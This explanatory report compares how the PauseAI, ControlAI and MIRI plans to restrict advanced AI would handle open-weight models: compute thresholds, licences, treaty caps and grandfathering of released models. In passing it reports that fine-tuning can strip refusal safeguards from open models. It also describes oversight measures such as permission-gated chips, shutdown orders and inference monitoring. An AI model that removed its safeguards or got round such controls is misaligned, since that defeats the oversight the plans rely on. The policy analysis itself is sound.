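# How plans to restrict advanced AI treat existing and smaller open models

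## Why do plans to restrict AI need special rules for open models?

An open model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model that anyone can download, run on their own hardware and alter. A closed model stays on the servers of the company that built it, which sells access to it. The difference matters because several campaign groups and research institutes now ask governments to ban, license or cap the development of the most powerful AI, which they believe could escape human control and cause human extinction. Most of their proposals take effect when a developer builds a new model. Existing open models are past that stage, and people all over the world have copies of them.

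### Weights, training and use

Today's leading AI models are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a very long list of numbers called weights. A leading model has hundreds of billions to trillions of weights, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). An automated process sets these numbers, and nobody can reliably tell from them what the model will do. Whoever has the weights can run the model. For example, most of the download for DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in early 2025, consists of its weights.

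*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) calls a model "open-weight", often shortened to "open", when anyone can download its weights and freely modify them. DeepSeek-R1 is an open model, while GPT-4, which the American company OpenAI released in March 2023, is closed. The paper avoids the term "open source" because many developers who publish weights withhold the training data or the full code, so users can run and change the model but could not rebuild it from scratch. The category is broad. In July 2025 Hugging Face, where developers usually publish open models, hosted more than 200,000 models for generating text, and among the ten most downloaded of these, some were about 400 times larger than others.

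Training is the process that sets a model's weights. Engineers measure the arithmetic it takes, called training compute, in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single step such as multiplying two numbers. DeepSeek-V3, an open model that Scher and colleagues place near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 (a 3 followed by 24 zeros) FLOP to train. Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip, is rated at 989 trillion FLOP per second, so a single H100 would need about 96 years to train it. Developers therefore use thousands of chips at once. Because chips differ in speed, planners count computing capacity in H100-equivalents. A cluster of 16 H100-equivalents can do as much arithmetic per second as 16 H100s.

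After the first large training run, developers nearly always train a model further, for instance to make it follow instructions or refuse dangerous requests. This is called post-training, and it includes fine-tuning, in which someone trains a finished model on a smaller, specialised set of data. A hospital that trained an open model on old discharge letters would be doing post-training. Inference means running a trained model to get outputs, as when a user asks a chatbot to translate a letter, and it does not change the weights. Scher and colleagues make the same distinction in their legal definitions, which count any process that optimises the weights as a training run, including fine-tuning, but exclude writing a better prompt.

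### PauseAI, ControlAI and MIRI

Three organisations have published plans that take quite different forms, but all three worry about superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks.

PauseAI, a campaign group, asks for a worldwide pause on training general AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. According to the 9 October 2024 version of its policy page, the pause should last until developers know how to build such systems safely and keep them under democratic control (PauseAI, 2024). The group accepts that this may never happen, and says training should then never resume.

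ControlAI is a non-profit that wants governments to prohibit the development of superintelligence worldwide, first through national laws and then by treaty. Miotti, davekasten and Tolga (2024) announced its main plan, *A Narrow Path*, on 7 October 2024. Two later documents propose putting parts of the plan into law. One is ControlAI's undated brief for US legislators, *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, and the other is a bill that Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced in the UK Parliament in September 2026.

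The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wants to halt progress towards superintelligence until researchers have solved alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals that people intend. MIRI says this could take decades. In November 2025, Scher and colleagues on its Technical Governance Team published the full text of an example treaty led by the United States and China. They describe the figures in the draft as best guesses.

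### Bans, licences and treaty caps

The UK bill is the clearest example of an outright ban. According to Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, it would create criminal offences, punishable by large fines or imprisonment, for developing an AI system that can seriously damage national security because it can neutralise or circumvent the human authorities in charge. This definition depends on what a system can do, regardless of its size. The bill would also restrict "precursors" to such systems, and its effect on open models would depend largely on how broadly the government defined that word. The bill has little chance of becoming law soon. Its next debate is on 13 November 2026, and it is unlikely to go much further without government support, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*.

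A licence is advance permission to do something, subject to conditions. ControlAI's brief for the United States proposes three kinds. Developers would need a training licence for any model above a set threshold of training compute, and would have to submit plans for managing the model's risks, including procedures for shutting it down. Large data centres would need a compute licence, which would require them to track their hardware and verify their customers' identities. Companies that build products on a licensed model would need an application licence and would have to declare each product's purpose and sector. Models below the compute threshold would not need a training licence, but the regulator could enforce prohibitions on particular dangerous capabilities in models of any size.

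A treaty cap is a limit that states agree on and enforce at home. Scher and colleagues compare theirs with the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. They would cap new training at 10^24 FLOP, about a third of the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3. Developers could train freely below a lower threshold, but between that threshold and the cap they would need approval and monitoring. Post-training would have a separate, lower cap.

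Real proposals mix these forms. PauseAI asks for a treaty that every member of the United Nations would sign. The treaty would conditionally ban the largest training runs and create an international agency to approve smaller runs above a certain size.

### Why most plans act on training

Planners would rather regulate models by what they can do. Scher and colleagues say so directly, but explain that they cannot because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before it is trained, and by the time anyone can test it, a dangerous model already exists. Regulators can know training compute in advance, so it serves as a rough substitute.

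Training near the frontier leaves physical traces because it takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips, and very large data centres are hard to hide because of their size and power use. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft treaty notes that most of the chips come from one designer, Nvidia, and one manufacturer, TSMC, which relies on machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. PauseAI cites the same concentration to argue that governments could oversee training worldwide. Use is far more scattered because small open models run on ordinary personal computers. To control inference there, a government would have to monitor private machines.

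The third reason, and the most important one for open models, is a judgement about risk. Scher and colleagues argue that if a model could do catastrophic harm merely by running, governments would have to control inference as well as training, which they describe as more invasive. Their plan does not restrict inference because they judged that nobody had yet trained such a model when they wrote, in late 2025. They say the plan would probably suffice if governments adopted it soon, but that delay could undermine it. By that reasoning, governments can tolerate existing open models only while no model in circulation is that dangerous.

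Critics doubt that training compute is the right thing to measure. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, argued that powerful AI systems now combine several models with other software, and that their abilities come increasingly from this combination and from the computing power used to run it. A rule that sorts models by training compute may therefore go out of date quickly. Scher and colleagues concede much of this. They cite an estimate that the FLOP needed to reach a given level of ability fall by a factor of three each year. At that rate, the training compute needed for a model like DeepSeek-V3 would fall from 3 × 10^24 FLOP to about 1.2 × 10^22 in five years. They propose letting officials lower the thresholds and restricting research into more efficient methods. PauseAI, which expects that people may one day train a superintelligence for a few thousand dollars, also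 suggests limits on publishing such methods.

Some plans also restrict how models are run. *Keep the Future Human*, a plan by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, proposes worldwide limits on inference compute as well as training compute. It also describes chips that run a model only while they hold a valid permission, so that an authority could switch the model off by withholding permission. PauseAI wants its proposed agency to approve each deployment, and ControlAI's *The Direct Institutional Plan* lists a requirement that companies show, before they run an AI system, that it will not use forbidden capabilities. Both requirements assume that a company decides when and how the model runs.

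### What is different about open models

Publishing a model's weights is irreversible. Anyone who has downloaded them can copy and share them indefinitely, and the developer cannot recall the copies or fix faults in them, even if testers later discover a dangerous ability. There is no close parallel in arms control. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent for setting limits below what already exists, required the naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships, but each government knew where its ships were. No government could list every copy of a popular open model, let alone prove to another government that it had destroyed them all.

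Open models also change after release. Developers train their models to refuse certain requests, but Özcan and colleagues report that users with the weights can remove such safeguards by fine-tuning, at little cost and effort. They also describe research in which well-meaning people accidentally weakened a model's safety training through small, harmless-looking changes that standard tests often missed. The model people are running a month after release may therefore differ from the one a regulator approved.

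Open models also need special rules because no company controls the copies after release. The operator of a closed model can refuse a customer, watch for misuse, or withdraw the model, and a government can order it to do any of these things. ControlAI's brief depends on such orders, since it would give a security board the power to shut down dangerous models. If the developer of an open model obeyed a shutdown order, copies held by others would keep running. Licence terms are a weak substitute. Meta, the owner of Facebook, forbade military use of its open models, but Özcan and colleagues note reports that people used them for Chinese military purposes anyway. The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, from July 2025, reflects the same difficulty by steering developers of open models towards safeguards and documentation before release.

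Özcan and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of an open model, though they warn against reading that as evidence of safety. They also credit open models with widening access to powerful tools and enabling new research, and they favour letting developers publish a model once they have shown that its risks are manageable. Scher and colleagues, who are much more pessimistic about AI, conclude that governments cannot feasibly stop people from using models already in circulation but can feasibly stop large modifications to them.

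### What a plan has to settle

A government that adopted any of these plans would first have to decide what happens to the open models people already have. It could exempt them from the new restrictions, which lawyers call grandfathering, or try to ban keeping, sharing or running them. If a plan doesn't address this, whoever drafts the law will have to decide.

A cap on initial training runs doesn't affect models that are already trained, so a plan without a rule for post-training would let people keep improving old models indefinitely. But a strict rule could also restrict a hospital that fine-tunes a model for its discharge letters.

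A plan can permit training without permitting release, so a developer may be allowed to train a new small model but not to publish its weights.

The last group is people with few chips: university laboratories, hobbyists and small companies. They may benefit from an exemption, or carve-out, which can be an explicit rule in their favour or the result of a threshold too high to affect them. An explicit exemption for universities covers them whatever they train, while a threshold protects anyone who stays under it, but only as long as the regulator doesn't lower it.

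## Which training runs does each plan ban, license or leave alone?

PauseAI, ControlAI and MIRI all sort training runs mainly by size, but they apply different rules to runs of the same size. ControlAI would require a licence for any general AI system trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, while PauseAI would forbid training such a system unless someone could guarantee that it was safe. The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted at MIRI would ban the training outright, along with runs of 10^24 FLOP. A single H100 working at its full rated speed would take about four months to perform 10^22 FLOP, 32 years for 10^24 and 320 years for 10^25.

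### Bans

Andrea Miotti, who later co-wrote *A Narrow Path*, proposed an early numerical ban in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (2023). Governments would prohibit AI systems above a "Moratorium Threshold" of 10^24 FLOP, including their possession and use, for both civilian and military purposes. Between that limit and a "Danger Threshold" of 10^21 FLOP, developers and users would have to show that they followed safety rules, for example by commissioning outside audits. One H100 can do 10^21 FLOP in about twelve days, so the rules would have covered models that someone with a single chip could train.

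Scher and colleagues also set the limit at 10^24 FLOP, but their ban applies only to training. Each government would have to stop any run above the limit, whether its own or a company's. Scher and colleagues chose a limit below the largest runs of 2025 because nobody knows at what scale a model becomes dangerous, and they think setting it too high would be far worse than setting it too low.

Chips can do arithmetic with longer or shorter numbers, and they perform more operations per second when the numbers are shorter. The draft counts either the operations a training run performs or the equivalent number of 16-bit operations, whichever is higher, so a developer can't lower the total by switching number formats. It separately bans post-training above 10^23 FLOP, mainly to prevent large modifications to models that predate the treaty.

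Under the treaty, a developer that crossed a limit without permission would be presumed to be trying to create superintelligence, even if it was training, say, a very large translation model. Other governments could respond with sanctions and, as a last resort, with sabotage or military strikes on the hardware.

PauseAI's October 2024 policy page treats a general AI system as "more powerful than GPT-4", and therefore covered by its ban, if it meets any one of three tests:

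- it has more than 10^12 (a trillion) parameters;
- its training takes more than 10^25 FLOP;
- people expect its capabilities to exceed those of GPT-4.

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, chiefly its weights, so the parameter test measures a model's size, while the FLOP test measures the computation used to train it. As a rule of thumb, training a language model takes about six FLOP per parameter for every token (a word or part of a word) of training text. At that rate, a trillion-parameter model would pass 10^25 FLOP after about 1.7 trillion tokens. The parameter test matters most for models that use only some of their parameters on each token, because they can be very large and still need comparatively little compute.

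The capability test could also cover runs well below the FLOP limit. Scher and colleagues cite a threefold yearly fall in the compute needed to match a given model. At that rate, a developer in 2026 could match a model that took 10^25 FLOP to train in 2023 with about 4 × 10^23 FLOP. The ban would apply to anyone who expected such a run to beat GPT-4, although it would use 25 times less compute than the limit. The test therefore gets stricter as methods improve, without anyone amending the treaty. PauseAI doesn't say who would predict a model's abilities or how they would be measured, and Scher and colleagues say nobody can confidently make such predictions before training.

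ControlAI would ban four things in models of any size, rather than set an amount of compute above which training is illegal: AI that surpasses human intelligence in general tasks, AI that escapes the environment its developers designed for it, AI that improves or develops other AI systems, and the building or deployment of "unbounded" systems, meaning those without a safety case. A safety case is a robust argument that the AI won't use the capabilities that worry regulators. The regulator could also stop an AI from using outside networks if it judged the access unsafe.

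ControlAI's rule on safety cases could take away much of the freedom that small models appear to have, because even a developer below 10^25 FLOP might have to produce a safety case. ControlAI's brief for other countries, its clearest text on this point, rules out any AI system that has no safety case. Its US brief bars systems "unless a robust safety case cannot be made", which means the opposite and looks like a drafting slip. ControlAI's *Response to Office of Science and Technology Policy RFI* (2025), a submission to the US government dated 14 March, has "can" instead of "cannot".

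ControlAI's ban on AI improving AI is also broad. It doesn't define "improve", so it might cover a small developer who uses one model's answers as training data for another. In the brief, the rule applies particularly to AI systems that humans did not directly write, which includes every neural network. The penalties are stiffest in the brief for other countries, where a regulator could revoke an offender's licences, delete its AI systems and pursue it in the criminal courts.

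### Approvals and licences

Scher and colleagues would allow training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP under close supervision. Before a run began, the government concerned would have to report it to the Coalition Technical Body, the international agency that would administer the treaty. The report would include all the training code and data and an estimate of the run's total FLOP. Agency staff would examine the data under rules meant to protect information such as medical records and trade secrets, and could deny the run if they didn't get enough access.

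Inspectors representing the United States and China would then have to approve the run in writing, at the training facility. Either side could refuse or demand changes. Once training started, the developer could make only small adjustments that the agency had approved in advance. The agency could ask for copies of the model during and after training, and could order a pause if it saw worrying abilities.

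Training runs above 10^22 FLOP could use only methods on an approved list, the AI Technique Whitelist. The agency would write the list, and the draft contains no sample of it. The list would probably have to be long, because the methods the draft elsewhere describes as used to create frontier models include network design, training algorithms, how engineers select or generate data, and how they divide the work between chips.

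The list helps enforce the treaty's ban on much research into better training methods, since an unfamiliar technique in a declared run would be evidence that somebody had broken the ban. But developers with harmless new ideas would also have to wait for the agency to list those ideas before using them in a run above 10^22 FLOP.

An earlier version of the treaty was easier on developers in this band. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, had the same three FLOP limits, but its article on training didn't include a list of approved techniques or require American and Chinese inspectors to sign off. If the agency didn't answer within 30 days, the run counted as approved, although the agency could keep extending its review by giving notice, and governments could appeal against excessive delay. The agency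 would also have kept the details of declared runs to itself unless it found a violation, whereas in the November 2025 version it passes them to the United States and China. Under the revision, a laboratory in Brazil, for example, would need written consent from the representatives of two foreign governments for a medium-sized run.

PauseAI would require a proposed agency's approval for training runs above a certain model size, and gives 1 billion parameters as an example. That is a thousandth of the size in PauseAI's ban, and for some runs it would be stricter than the MIRI draft. By the same rule of thumb, training a billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10^21 FLOP. The MIRI draft would leave that run alone, but under PauseAI's example threshold, a slightly larger model trained on the same text would need the agency's approval. PauseAI sets no criteria for approving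 these smaller runs and no deadline for a decision.

ControlAI would require developers to hold a licence for training runs above 10^25 FLOP, ten times the level at which Scher and colleagues would ban training. Cloud providers and data centres would need a compute licence to operate above 10^17 FLOP per second, the rated speed of about 100 H100s. A data centre at that threshold would need just over three years at full speed to perform 10^25 FLOP, so a developer could hardly reach the training threshold in a reasonable time without using licensed facilities or combining several smaller ones.

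The application licence would cover products built on approved models and modifications to those models, particularly modifications that make them more capable. Approval would be automatic for applications that closely resembled a licensed one and did not significantly increase capability, although under the US brief they might still need approval from, for example, a medical regulator. ControlAI wants companies to declare purposes and sectors because a company might otherwise develop a dangerous general-purpose model while seeking approval only for one narrow use. Since the licence concerns applications of licensed models, a product built on a new model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP would apparently not need one.

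Compute might not be the only trigger for needing a licence. ControlAI says its regulator would oversee companies whose models exceed "certain compute thresholds and general intelligence benchmarks", but it names no benchmark or score. If a regulator adopted a benchmark, a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP could conceivably need a licence because of its test score. These figures come from ControlAI's briefs for legislators. Miotti and colleagues present *A Narrow Path* itself as proposals in three phases, beginning with safety.

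### Small runs and narrow AI

Scher and colleagues would let people train models with less than 10^22 FLOP without reporting to anyone. They say models of this size have so far appeared innocuous. They also estimate that 16 H100s would take about a week to reach the limit, so a hobbyist would be unlikely to cross it by accident. The treaty's research rules have no minimum size, so they would still apply. They restrict work that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, as well as methods for training dangerous systems outside monitored facilities. Someone could train a small chatbot with known methods, but might break the rules by using small models to develop a better method.

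PauseAI separately proposes a ban on training AI systems on copyrighted material. It presents the ban as a way to slow AI development as well as to deal with copyright, and the proposal sets no minimum size. Much of the text on the web is copyrighted, so the ban could affect small language models more than any of the compute limits would.

All three groups want to preserve narrow AI, meaning systems built for a particular kind of task. Only PauseAI's ban, which covers general systems, makes a general exception for narrow ones, such as image recognition for diagnosing cancer. But its approval rule refers to "AI models" above a certain size, so it's unclear whether a hospital would need the agency's permission to train a diagnostic model with 2 billion parameters.

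Scher and colleagues would have the agency handle narrow AI case by case. It could authorise exemptions for medical technology, self-driving vehicles, safety evaluations and other activities that its Director-General considered safe. Some exemptions might permit supervised training above 10^24 FLOP, and others might create a presumption that the agency will approve runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. Either the United States or China could veto any of them. A medical model would face the ordinary limits until the agency granted an exemption.

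That default matters because the treaty defines AI very broadly. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the definition may be too broad and say further work should exclude obviously safe software such as spellcheckers and image recognition. The treaty would permit and encourage narrow research in fields such as drug discovery, climate modelling and task-specific robotics, as long as it doesn't advance general abilities.

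ControlAI told the US government that "tool" or "narrow" AI could be powerful for purposes ranging from cancer research to national security. But ControlAI's licensing scheme has no exception for such systems. A narrow model that took more than 10^25 FLOP to train would need the same licence as a general one, so the scheme favours narrow AI mainly because such models usually need less compute.

### Who may change the limits

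FLOP limits need revising as training methods improve. At the rate Scher and colleagues cite, the compute needed to train a model like DeepSeek-V3 would fall to their cap in about a year, and they expect some progress to continue despite their research ban. The paper they presented at a 2026 conference on safe and ethical AI still has the limits of 10^24 and 10^22 FLOP.

They would let the agency revise the limits without a new treaty. The Director-General would propose changes, which the Executive Council could block. The Council would initially consist of the United States and China, each with a veto. To inform these decisions, the agency could test models from declared runs to see how capable models trained with a given amount of compute now are.

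The Director-General would also have an emergency power to change a FLOP limit immediately, for 30 days, if waiting would pose a security risk. A small developer could then need permission for a training run that needed none the day before. After 30 days the change would lapse unless the Executive Council approved it, so either country could end it. The draft has no rule on whether the Director-General could then impose the same change again.

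Scher and colleagues value the vetoes because they make it hard to relax the limits under short-term political pressure, but the vetoes also make it hard to tighten the limits permanently. If the agency found that models trained with 10^22 FLOP had become dangerous and China or the United States disagreed, any lower limit it set would last only a month. Other countries could suggest amendments and attend a review conference every three years, but they would have no vote.

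The version on the If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies website spread control much more widely. Its council had 15 seats, five for the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten for elected countries. If the members couldn't agree on a change to the limits within 24 hours, a majority would decide. Exemptions for uses such as medicine needed two thirds of the votes. The Director-General had the same 30-day power, but no country could veto what followed. The United States or China could therefore have lost a vote on how large a model its companies might train.

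ControlAI would have a board of experts, advised by a group of scientists, define the compute thresholds and the capabilities that require a licence. It doesn't propose a lower limit on the thresholds, a notice period, or a vote in the legislature. A developer training a model with 5 × 10^24 FLOP would therefore need no licence at first, but would have no assurance that this would last.

PauseAI's capability test adjusts by itself, and PauseAI expects its list of dangerous capabilities to change over time. But it describes no procedure for changing its limits on parameters and FLOP, which would presumably stay in place until governments renegotiated them. Miotti's 2023 treaty would require governments to meet at least once a year to review its limits, which he expected them to lower. An international agency would later take over the reviews, and could lift the ban if it had compelling evidence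 that it could build human-level AI and superintelligence safely.

### The limits side by side

The table compares the three current plans with the 2023 treaty.

| | PauseAI | Scher and colleagues (MIRI) | ControlAI | Miotti (2023 treaty) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Banned** | General systems with over 10^12 parameters, over 10^25 FLOP or expected capabilities beyond GPT-4, unless safety is guaranteed | Training over 10^24 FLOP; post-training over 10^23 FLOP | No compute limit; four prohibitions for models of any size | Systems over 10^24 FLOP, including possession and use; human-level AI at any size |
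| **Needs approval or a licence** | Runs above a certain size, for example 1 billion parameters | Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Training over 10^25 FLOP; data centres over 10^17 FLOP per second; applications of licensed models | No licence, but safety rules between 10^21 and 10^24 FLOP |
| **Left alone** | Smaller runs, apart from the copyright ban | Runs below 10^22 FLOP, apart from the research rules | Runs below 10^25 FLOP, apart from the four prohibitions | Systems below 10^21 FLOP, unless a country adds its own rules |
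| **Narrow AI** | Outside the ban; unclear for approvals | Exemptions case by case | No exemption from licences | No exemption |
| **Who changes the limits** | No procedure | The agency, subject to a US or Chinese veto; 30-day emergency power | A board of experts | Yearly conference, later an agency |

The plans differ widely on a general-purpose model trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP. Scher and colleagues would ban the run, while ControlAI would require no training licence. The run is below PauseAI's FLOP limit, but PauseAI would still ban it if the developer expected the model to beat GPT-4. Otherwise, the developer would probably need approval, because a model of that scale would almost certainly have more than a billion parameters.

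The MIRI draft would allow a training run of 10^23 FLOP if it used approved methods and both inspectors signed. PauseAI is stricter only for small runs. Training a model with 2 billion parameters on half a trillion tokens would take about 6 × 10^21 FLOP. Under the MIRI draft, the developer could start without telling anyone, but under PauseAI's example figure, they would need an international agency's permission.

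## Could people keep and run open models that are already released?

Under all three plans, people could probably keep the open models they have, because the compute limits apply to training. Only Scher and colleagues discuss this directly, in the notes that explain the articles of their draft treaty.

Grandfathering an open model can mean letting people keep it, run it, host it or sell access to it. A hospital that has downloaded DeepSeek-V3 is keeping a copy, and it runs the model when staff use it to summarise a letter. Hugging Face hosts the model by offering its weights for anyone to download. A cloud company sells access when it runs the model on its own servers and charges customers for the answers. Governments could easily find the hosting website and the cloud company, but not every private copy.

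### The MIRI draft

By the time the treaty takes effect, developers will have published the weights of many models above its limit, so Scher and colleagues call it "not feasible" to stop people using them. They estimate that developers had trained 50 to 100 models above 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. MIRI cites an estimate that about 30 models had passed 10^25 FLOP as of 2025.

The draft does not ban keeping a copy of a released model. It forbids deploying superintelligence, which it defines as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, but nobody has built such a system.

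Running an old model would also stay legal, though the conditions depend on the hardware. People could use up to 16 H100-equivalents without any monitoring. MIRI puts an H100 at three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, so the limit equals 48 to 160 home computers. That is enough to run a very large model such as DeepSeek-V3, whose parameters, about 671 billion, would fit in the memory of nine H100s at one byte each. A law firm could therefore run it in its own server room without monitoring.

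Owners of larger clusters would have 120 days to register them and place them in monitored facilities. Big data centres could usually stay where they are, and Scher and colleagues want inspectors to start monitoring them without interrupting the models running there. Smaller clusters might have to move into a larger facility, but their owners would keep the chips and use them remotely, much as cloud customers do now.

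Inspectors would then check that the chips were running old models and not training new ones. One method is to require slow cables between chips, because training with 2025 algorithms needs much faster connections than inference does. The chips could still run models but could hardly train them. Slow cables might also slow down the largest models, which run across several chips at once.

Owners running old models at this scale would have to switch off any group of chips whose use the agency decided it couldn't verify, even if those chips had only ever run a chatbot. The Executive Council could also limit how many AI chips the world makes each year, allowing for replacements and modest growth. Scher and colleagues note that AI chips typically last only a few years, so the long-term freedom to run large open models would depend on that quota.

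The rules are harsher for countries outside the treaty. People there would keep their downloaded weights, but members would normally refuse to sell AI chips there. A country that withdrew would have to give 12 months' notice and hand over or disable all its clusters above 16 H100-equivalents. It would also have to help inspectors certify that it could no longer deploy "dangerous AI systems", which here include systems above the treaty's thresholds. Read literally, this covers DeepSeek-V3, even though members could keep running it.

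The draft has no rule on hosting weights. It forbids governments from hosting banned research, but the example in the notes is a researcher operating chips in another country, and the notes don't mention model files. DeepSeek published a detailed description of its training methods along with the weights of V3. If the agency classed some of those methods as banned research, a website might have to take down the description but be able to keep offering the model.

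Companies could sell access to old models from monitored data centres. Scher and colleagues expect existing versions of ChatGPT to remain available this way, and present this as a reason for countries to join. They also suggest that members could, if necessary, stop people in non-member countries from renting AI chips or using models over the internet. That would hurt users of closed models most, since anyone who had downloaded an open model could still run it on their own machine.

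### PauseAI and ControlAI

The October 2024 version of PauseAI's policy page has no explicit rule on recalling or possessing existing models. It mentions them once, in a warning that new methods of running AI could "drastically change what can be done with existing models". PauseAI suggests limiting the publication of such methods. The warning would matter only if people still had the models.

It is less clear whether people could run these models or sell access to them, because PauseAI wants an international agency to approve deployments. The agency would first have to establish that a model had no dangerous capabilities, partly through red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The proposal doesn't define deployment or set a minimum model size or start date. A cloud company that has sold access to DeepSeek-V3 since 2025 might need approval to continue, might need it only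 to launch a new product, or might not need it at all. It is also unclear whether a person who runs the model at home is deploying it.

PauseAI would also make developers liable for crimes that people commit with the developers' AI systems. If this applied to open models that are already released, developers would be responsible for copies they cannot recall or monitor. They might remove the official downloads, but this would not affect the copies people already have.

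PauseAI's plan would let people keep using existing open models that already outperform the original GPT-4, but nobody could train such models again without a guarantee of safety. The MIRI draft would have the same effect for open models trained above 10^24 FLOP. Both plans would make the old models more valuable, because developers could not legally replace them with better ones.

ControlAI's brief for US legislators has no rule on models released before the law takes effect. It neither exempts them nor orders anyone to stop using them, and its licences don't fit them well. A developer needs a training licence before training starts, so existing models have missed that stage. An application licence covers products built on "a licensed model", which an old open model is not. A regulator could conclude that a product built on an old model needs no licence, or that it can't get one.

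DeepSeek-V3's training took less than 10^25 FLOP, so it wouldn't have needed a licence. It would be harder to tell how the law applies to an open model trained above that threshold before the law existed.

ControlAI's four prohibitions could affect old models of any size, because they have no start date and one of them covers deployment as well as development. A company that still offered an old open model might have to produce a safety case for it. The board could also order dangerous old models shut down. Hosting websites and cloud companies could obey such an order, but private copies would keep running. The identity checks in ControlAI's compute licence would help officials find people who rent large numbers of chips to run an open model.

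A ban on possessing models can at least be drafted, as Miotti's proposed 2023 treaty shows. Read literally, the treaty would have outlawed every copy of DeepSeek-V3. ControlAI's brief for the United States contains no such ban.

| | Scher and colleagues (MIRI) | PauseAI | ControlAI (US brief) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Keeping a copy** | No ban | No rule | No rule |
| **Running it** | Free up to 16 H100-equivalents, monitored above that | Unclear whether private use is a deployment | No exemption from the four prohibitions |
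| **Hosting it for download** | No rule on weights | No rule | No rule, but a shutdown order might apply |
| **Selling access** | Allowed from monitored data centres | May need approval as a deployment | Unclear, because the model has no licence |

### How far do open models trail closed ones?

Scher and colleagues would not restrict inference because they judged in August 2025 that existing AI systems did not obviously seem capable enough for running them to bring superintelligence much closer. They would change their minds if a model could do a substantial part of AI research itself, or could cause catastrophic harm merely by running.

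Their judgement also covered closed models, so it applied more strongly to open ones, which are usually weaker. How long it stays true of open models depends on how quickly they catch up with closed ones. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open models were about four months behind the best closed ones. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, put the gap at four to seven months on cyber tasks.

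A gap of a few months is most worrying in hacking. By March 2026, Anthropic had found that its closed model Mythos could hack at the level of a nation state, according to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026), a post marking a year since the book of that name. If the British estimate held for this ability, open models would have reached it between July and October 2026. In November, thezvi's weekly news digest, *AI #193*, reported that GLM 5.3, an open model, could compromise the Firefox web browser. Breaking into one browser doesn't show that GLM 5.3 had caught up with Mythos, but governments would find this sort of ability hard to take back.

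The evidence on AI research points the other way, at least for now. In *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem*, danielms (2026), who supports halting frontier development, argues that current open models cannot begin recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build successively better AI systems. In danielms's view, the models aren't intelligent enough and can't work on their own for long enough. Smaller companies also lack the enormous computing power this research requires. danielms concludes that the gap between open models and the ones leading companies use internally is large and probably widening.

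danielms works for a company that serves open models, and so has an interest in the conclusion. But the point about internal models is important for reading the other estimates. Someone who compares open models with products on sale will find a smaller gap than someone who compares them with what Anthropic or OpenAI has not yet released. For the exemption, the important measure is what an open model can do, whatever its distance from the frontier. A widening gap would be little comfort if open models were still improving quickly.

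Closed models may be nearing the point where Scher and colleagues would want controls on inference. According to thezvi, Anthropic has warned in its US filing to go public that it "may imminently" see dramatically faster progress because of AI, as defined in its safety policy. If that happened and open models reached the same point some months later, Scher and colleagues' stated reason for leaving old models alone would no longer hold.

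The treaty's chip limits would provide some protection, because people outside monitored facilities could run an old open model on only 16 H100-equivalents, far too few for research that depends on very large experiments. But other research needs much less computing power. Scher and colleagues worry about entirely different approaches to AI that a few researchers could pursue on ordinary hardware, and they admit that these would be hard to detect. An open model good enough to act as a research assistant would add to such a group's capacity for research. Scher and colleagues' ban on research would still apply to people who used an old model in this way, but governments could enforce it only after finding those people.

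### Why the start date matters

The draft counts every model created before the treaty takes effect as an old model, so the exemption would cover anything released by that day. If open models trail closed ones by four to seven months, the strongest exempted open models would be about as good as the best closed models from four to seven months earlier.

When Scher and colleagues published their draft in November 2025, the strongest closed models that open ones could be expected to match were from April to July of that year. Open models near the frontier included DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which took about 5 × 10^24. If the treaty had started in November 2026, the strongest closed models that open ones could be expected to match would have been from April to July 2026, after Anthropic's discovery about Mythos. Each year of delay exempts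 another year's worth of models, even though the treaty's FLOP limits stay the same.

In the July 2026 conference version of their paper, Scher and colleagues still wrote that the plan would be technically enough if governments implemented it "today". By then, the models that the treaty would leave in circulation had changed considerably.

MIRI expects governments to adopt the treaty in stages. In its summary, the United States and China first promise not to use AI for purposes such as attacks on critical infrastructure, then tell each other about large training runs, and only later negotiate limits. The stages have no dates. Developers could release open models throughout the early stages, and all of those models would be exempt when the limits took effect.

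A known start date could also speed up releases. A company that expected a ban would have a reason to finish its largest model beforehand and, if it favoured open models, to publish it. Closed models trained before the date could join the exempted group later if someone leaked or stole their weights. Lawmakers can reduce these effects by giving old models a deadline instead of permanently exempting them, as the EU's AI Act does for general-purpose models already on the market.

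Scher and colleagues list working with China on standards for open weights and for testing models among the steps governments could take immediately, to reduce the risk of biological and similar weapons. If such standards kept the most dangerous models from being published, the exemption would cover safer ones. The paper gives no detail on what the standards would require.

Controls on inference would be hard to add after a dangerous model had been released. Scher and colleagues expect that it would take two to five years to develop chips that authorities could reliably monitor remotely, and perhaps one or two more to refit old chips. Software updates to existing chips wouldn't solve the problem, because owners could decline to install them. A government that waited for evidence of danger before designing these controls might spend years without them.

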